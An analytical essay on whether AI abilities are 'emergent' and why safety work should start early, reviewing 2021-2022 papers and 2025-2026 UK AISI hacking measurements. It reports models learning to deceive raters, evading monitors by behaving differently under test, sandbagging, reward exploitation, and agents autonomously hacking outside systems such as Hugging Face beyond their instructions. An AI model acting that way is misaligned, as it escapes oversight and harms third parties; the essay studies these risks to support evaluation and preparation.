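3. Any set of tests will therefore miss some of what a model can do.

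Bommasani and his co-authors doubt two obvious ways around the problem. The first is to rely on the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower loss has usually gone with better performance at other things, but they expect this link to break down for more varied abilities. The second is to average a model's scores over many tasks. That average partly measures how well developers adapted the model to each task, and it covers only the tasks they chose. Bommasani and his co-authors recommend exploring models directly, but in a more organized way than the tinkering that turned up in-context learning. They also recommend borrowing tests that psychologists use on people, such as tests of grammar or social bias.

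This argument depends on "emergent" meaning "unanticipated". A skill could improve slowly over ten generations of models and still go unnoticed if nobody tested for it. Hand-written software can also have unanticipated capabilities. Programmers who tested whether the logging library Log4j recorded events properly would not have learned that it could also fetch programs from other computers. Training makes the problem worse because people can search hand-written code for functions that nobody tested, but they cannot yet search GPT-3's parameters in the same way.

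### Goals that nobody set

Section 4.9 of the report is about AI safety. For the previous decade, much of that field had studied reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as possible. The danger is that the reward may be badly chosen. The report mentions a program for landing aircraft that got a perfect score by applying huge forces, which exploited a flaw in the simulator.

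Bommasani and colleagues argue that goal-directed behaviour may appear even in a language model that learns only to predict text and gets no reward for reaching a goal. Its training text includes people pursuing goals, for instance by trying to persuade one another. To predict such text well, the model may acquire a general ability to construct arguments, which a suitable prompt could bring out. Similarly, a robot that learns by imitating people in videos might punch its operator if some of the videos show boxing.

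Here "emergent" has to mean "not trained for", in that nobody intended the behaviour. The argument would fail under the stricter sense, that the data contained nothing relevant, because the robot learns to punch from the boxing videos. Somebody who had looked through the videos could have foreseen the problem. Documenting data, as Bender and colleagues recommended, would therefore address part of this risk.

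Their other route to goal-directed behaviour is harder to foresee. If developers train many agents together in a detailed simulated world, the agents may learn without examples to mislead one another and plan strategically, because it helps them win. The hide-and-seek agents learned to build forts in this way, although their developers had expected four of the six strategies that appeared.

### Three obstacles to forecasting

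Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons why developers find it hard to forecast a foundation model's abilities.

People can apply a large pretrained model to almost anything, so a list of current and planned applications will leave out some of its eventual uses.

The safety section describes capabilities as emergent because "they grow and change in unexpected ways as models scale", so it uses "emergent" to mean both scale-dependent and unanticipated. Its example is controlling a model by prompting, of which GPT-2 had shown "only the barest glimpses". Those glimpses were still a warning sign, so the example shows only that people failed to extrapolate from the evidence they had.

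A single model's abilities depend on how people prompt it. GPT-3 became much better at addition when users put commas in the numbers. A tester who left out the commas would have underestimated it, and nobody can try every possible wording. Suppose one wording in 200 brings out an ability. An evaluator who tries 50 random wordings will miss the ability 78% of the time (0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78), and would need to try about 600 to reduce that to 5%.

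This last obstacle arises even with a single finished model, so it doesn't depend on size or on how suddenly abilities appear. It also means that many failures don't prove a model lacks an ability, because someone else may find the right prompt, though one success proves that the model has it.

### Abilities that spread faster than institutions respond

Steinhardt makes the most direct argument for starting early. It has four steps:

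1. As models grow, they will routinely acquire new abilities, some of them dangerous.
2. An ability takes between six months and five years to go from its first signs to being widespread.
3. Institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology.
4. People therefore need to start work well before a dangerous ability arrives. Steinhardt suggests thinking a decade ahead.

For the third step, he cites the coronavirus pandemic, which took more than a year to get a full policy response, and global warming, which still lacks one after decades. He thinks homogenization makes matters worse because companies cannot easily replace a model and the data behind it once many products depend on them.

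The second step is weaker. It generalizes from a few examples, such as arithmetic and learning from examples in a prompt, and the upper limit of its range is ten times the lower one. If an ability takes five years to spread and a government takes two to respond, the government will be in time. The argument works when abilities spread quickly or institutions respond slowly, and nobody in 2021 could say which dangerous abilities would spread quickly. It still supports starting early if the burden of doing so is small compared with the harm of being late.

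Steinhardt was most concerned about automated hacking and deception. Automated hacking could give criminals new means of attack before anyone could respond. He expected deception to arise from ordinary training. When people rate a model's answers and developers train it to get high ratings, an answer that only looks good is rewarded as much as one that is good. A model that is better at planning and more aware of its circumstances would be better able to mislead the people who rate it.

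Steinhardt could name these dangers in advance, so his argument can't depend on abilities being completely unforeseeable. He writes that the future is uncertain but "not unknowable", and recommends forecasting. His argument requires that abilities grow with scale and spread faster than people respond.

### Searching for hazards before they cause harm

Steinhardt also co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda published a month after the Stanford report. The paper discusses "emergent hazardous capabilities" as a form of hidden function. The limits of older models were usually obvious, since a network that learned to classify handwritten digits could do little else. Large models often have abilities that their designers don't notice at first. For example, users of one image-generating system discovered after its release that adding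 "generated by Unreal Engine", a reference to a video game engine, to a prompt noticeably improved the pictures.

Hendrycks and colleagues' Unreal Engine example is an ability that nobody had thought to try, while their GPT-3 arithmetic example is one that smaller versions of the model lacked. They treat both as the same problem, which is reasonable for their purposes because a company cannot safely release a model if it doesn't know what the model can do, whatever the reason.

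Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that some abilities may be hard to monitor. In an experiment with simple digital organisms, the organisms evolved to detect when the researcher was testing them and to "play dead" until the test was over. Volkswagen sold cars that could evade emissions tests. Under the Stanford definition, only the organisms' behavior was emergent, because engineers designed Volkswagen's evasion. The two cases show that evading a monitor can be advantageous, whether or not anyone intended it. An advanced model could learn to deceive people without any malice if deception raised their approval.

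Much of their case for an early start does not depend on emergence and would apply even to a technology whose abilities everyone could predict. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. The internet's designers gave little thought to security, and decades of repairs have not made up for it. It also takes time to find flaws in solutions. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for years before somebody found the mistake.

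Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that large research groups scan their models for many possible abilities, including ones that no model has yet shown, and keep adding tests. They would also like to predict a model's abilities from its parameters alone. To check that such methods work, researchers could hide a known function in a model and see whether the methods find it. Even when researchers find a dangerous ability, it is hard to tell whether further training has removed it or only concealed it.

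### Predictable averages and unpredictable tasks

In 2021 developers could already predict a larger model's loss quite accurately, which seems to conflict with all this talk of the unforeseen. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, explain how the two fit together. The researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, point out that any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict. In symbols, the overall loss is a weighted average,

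L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

where Lᵢ is the loss on one kind of text and wᵢ is that kind's share of the whole. Suppose that sums make up one token in a million and that the loss on them drops from 5 to 0.1 between one model and the next. The overall loss changes by 0.0000049, which nobody would notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, which is harder to predict from day to day than the average for a season.

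They also argue that predictable loss gives companies an incentive to build larger models quickly, because they can estimate what they will get for their money. But loss has little to do with the risk. Companies cannot predict a model's particular abilities, so they cannot foresee what will happen when they release it.

One of their examples of an abrupt change comes from Google models that write programs. The share of generated programs that solved a problem rose from 6% to 13% when the models roughly doubled in size, from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, after very little improvement over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Schaeffer and colleagues' later criticism of all-or-nothing scores applies to examples like this, since a program with one mistake usually counts as a failure.

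Ganguli and colleagues' experiment on criminal records does not have this weakness. They used data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked language models of increasing size to predict whether each would reoffend. They compared the answers with COMPAS, a risk score that American courts have used. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, and COMPAS 66%. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black people as for white people when the prompt mentioned race. The ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left race out, and 1.92 for COMPAS. The researchers think nobody should use language models for this purpose, and chose it because the harm would be plain.

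Ganguli and colleagues describe the result as "abrupt emergence", which does not match their own findings. The models' accuracy at predicting reoffending rose as they grew, and the racial ratio climbed smoothly from about 12 billion parameters. The only sudden change was that someone tested the models on this task. The researchers found a similar smooth rise with size in how often models produced rude or disrespectful text.

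### Slow change that nobody measures

Most of these arguments would survive if every ability improved gradually.

| Argument | Meaning of "emergent" it needs | Is gradual change enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests miss abilities that nobody named | Unanticipated | Yes |
| Models pick up goals from human data | Not trained for | Yes |
| Small models are a poor guide to large ones | Scale-dependent and unanticipated | Yes, if people extrapolate badly |
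| Failed prompts do not rule an ability out | Unanticipated | Yes, even in a single model |
| Institutions respond too slowly | Scale-dependent | Yes, if the ability spreads faster than they respond |
| A dangerous ability may arrive with no warning | Abrupt | No |

Some arithmetic shows why. Let h₁ be the level of an ability when somebody first measures it, h₂ the level at which it becomes dangerous, and d the time it takes to double. If it grows at a perfectly steady rate, the warning time is

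W = d × log₂(h₂ / h₁)

Suppose that the ability is hacking, that researchers measure it by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and that it becomes dangerous at eight hours. (The eight hours are only for illustration.)

| | Doubles every 8 months | Doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| First measured at 15 minutes | 40 months | 23.5 months |
| First measured at 2 hours | 16 months | 9.4 months |

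The ability grows without a sudden jump in all four cases, but the warning time ranges from more than three years to less than one. A government that needs two and a half years to pass a law would be in time only if the ability doubled slowly and researchers started measuring early. Doubts about whether abilities appear suddenly therefore weaken the claim that there will be no warning, but they leave the rest of the case for early preparation largely unchanged.

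### The case for better measures

Someone who accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism can be more optimistic. If abilities look unpredictable mostly because of crude scores, researchers could predict them by finding a graded measure, plotting it and extrapolating. Governments could then prepare for specific abilities at roughly known dates, which is cheaper and easier to justify than preparing for the unknown.

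This is a serious objection to the second of the report's three obstacles, that abilities change unexpectedly with scale. It is much weaker against the other two, because a measure of one ability cannot reveal an ability that nobody has named or a prompt that nobody has tried. But both Steinhardt, and Hendrycks and colleagues, named hacking and deception in 2021, so researchers had time to develop measures for them. Hendrycks and colleagues had also asked for work on extrapolating future abilities. If better measures are enough to give warning, researchers should have had warning of hacking.

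### Forecasting automated hacking

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a measure of this kind built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests advanced models. Researchers estimate how long a human expert would take to complete each of a set of hacking tasks, and they timed experts on over a third of the tasks. They then calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. This length changes gradually as models improve, even though a model either completes a given task or does not.

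Models improved faster than early results suggested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 to completing half of them. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9, so plans based on the earlier estimate were far off within months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI wrote that it could not tell whether these models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

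Lyptus Research, a separate group, found something similar when it tested models with the help of ten security professionals. It estimated that offensive cyber capabilities had a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The best models had also reached the top of the scale, where it is least informative about their abilities. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, partly because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a length. The direction of the trend is still well supported, since leaving out any single model changed the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

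AISI therefore also uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, and that an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. AISI had spent five months building the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

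Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would pass the test. This is a problem for the optimistic view, because the forecasters had some of the best measurements in the world of the relevant ability and were still wrong about when a model would pass a particular test.

A change from no successes to only successes may not be emergence in the abrupt sense, because a modest improvement could produce it. An earlier AISI range has 32 steps. If a model had to get all 32 right in a row, it would succeed 3% of the time with a 0.9 probability of getting each step right, and 72% of the time with a 0.99 probability. This is only a rough illustration, since real models can retry a failed step. There is also little reason to call the change scale-dependent, since AISI compared successive models rather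 than several sizes of one model. In an earlier test, a later version of Mythos Preview solved a range that no model had solved before, which is evidence that an ability can improve noticeably without a new model release.

The December result has limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the simulated network. Mathur reports that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI, however, considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

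Researchers could see for two years that models were getting steadily better at hacking, as Steinhardt and Hendrycks et al. expected in 2021. But the rate of improvement was a surprise, as were the dates when models passed particular tests.

### An attack without an attacker

The 2021 forecasts about hacking mostly concerned misuse, in which a person directs a model to attack someone. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them. They gained access to Hugging Face's production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, which also reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached outside systems in a separate incident.

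ITPro describes these as cases in which agents hacked into outside systems autonomously, so the Hugging Face incident supports the hacking forecasts only in part. People had expected the ability, but its use was closer to what the Stanford report's safety section had described, with models pursuing goals that nobody had set. The surprise was what the models did with an ability that their developers knew about and were testing, so even a perfect forecast of how well they could hack would not have prevented the incident.

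### How fast institutions moved

Steinhardt's premise about slow institutions has mixed support. OpenAI, for example, first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity risk in February 2026, and its *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards with each launch since then. By September 2026, OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the next level up.

The British government moved faster to secure its own computer systems than to change the law. In October 2026, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said a central monitoring service had cut the time it takes to repair known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In the same speech, he promised amendments to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the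 plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

Better measures can give warning only if institutions are able to apply them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the US government had for a time prevented foreign testing bodies from examining new American models, and that AISI had only recently resumed its tests.

After the December result, Haigh advised organisations to keep tested backups, protect administrators' accounts and take offline any old systems they cannot repair. He acknowledged that none of this was new. That is a reason to start early that does not depend on forecasting an ability. A tested backup is useful whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign government or a model, and a company that had followed the advice in 2021 would have been better prepared for abilities that nobody had yet seen.

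### Deception

Deceiving someone means misleading them in a way that serves some purpose, not just saying something false. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues already had evidence that larger language models repeated common misconceptions more often, and that models sometimes gave worse answers than they could. Both findings concern honesty, but a model can repeat a popular mistake because it appears often in the training text, without anything like an aim.

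The incidents of 2026 are more serious, though they are not clearly deception either. In July, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The episode was certainly a surprise, but an agent can exceed its instructions openly. Ten runs in a single evaluation do not show a trend, and the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use because AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters.

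Emergent misalignment also surprised the researchers who found it, and it occurs in small models too, so developers cannot assume that small models are free of it.

None of this tests Steinhardt's prediction that deception will become more common as models get better at planning and at understanding their situation. Testing it would require running the same deception test on a series of increasingly capable models, and even then the results would be hard to interpret. A model that fails a hacking test has probably not learned to hack, at least with that prompt, but a model that shows no deception may be honest or may have recognized the test, like the organisms that played dead. A falling score could therefore reflect more honesty or better concealment, and the case for better measures is weakest for deception.

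Hendrycks and colleagues propose planting hidden behaviour in models to see whether detectors find it, which is a partial remedy. If a detector catches nine of ten models trained to lie about a certain subject, researchers learn something about the detector, but not whether it would catch a model that had learned to lie by itself. That model might lie in a way no researcher had thought of planting.
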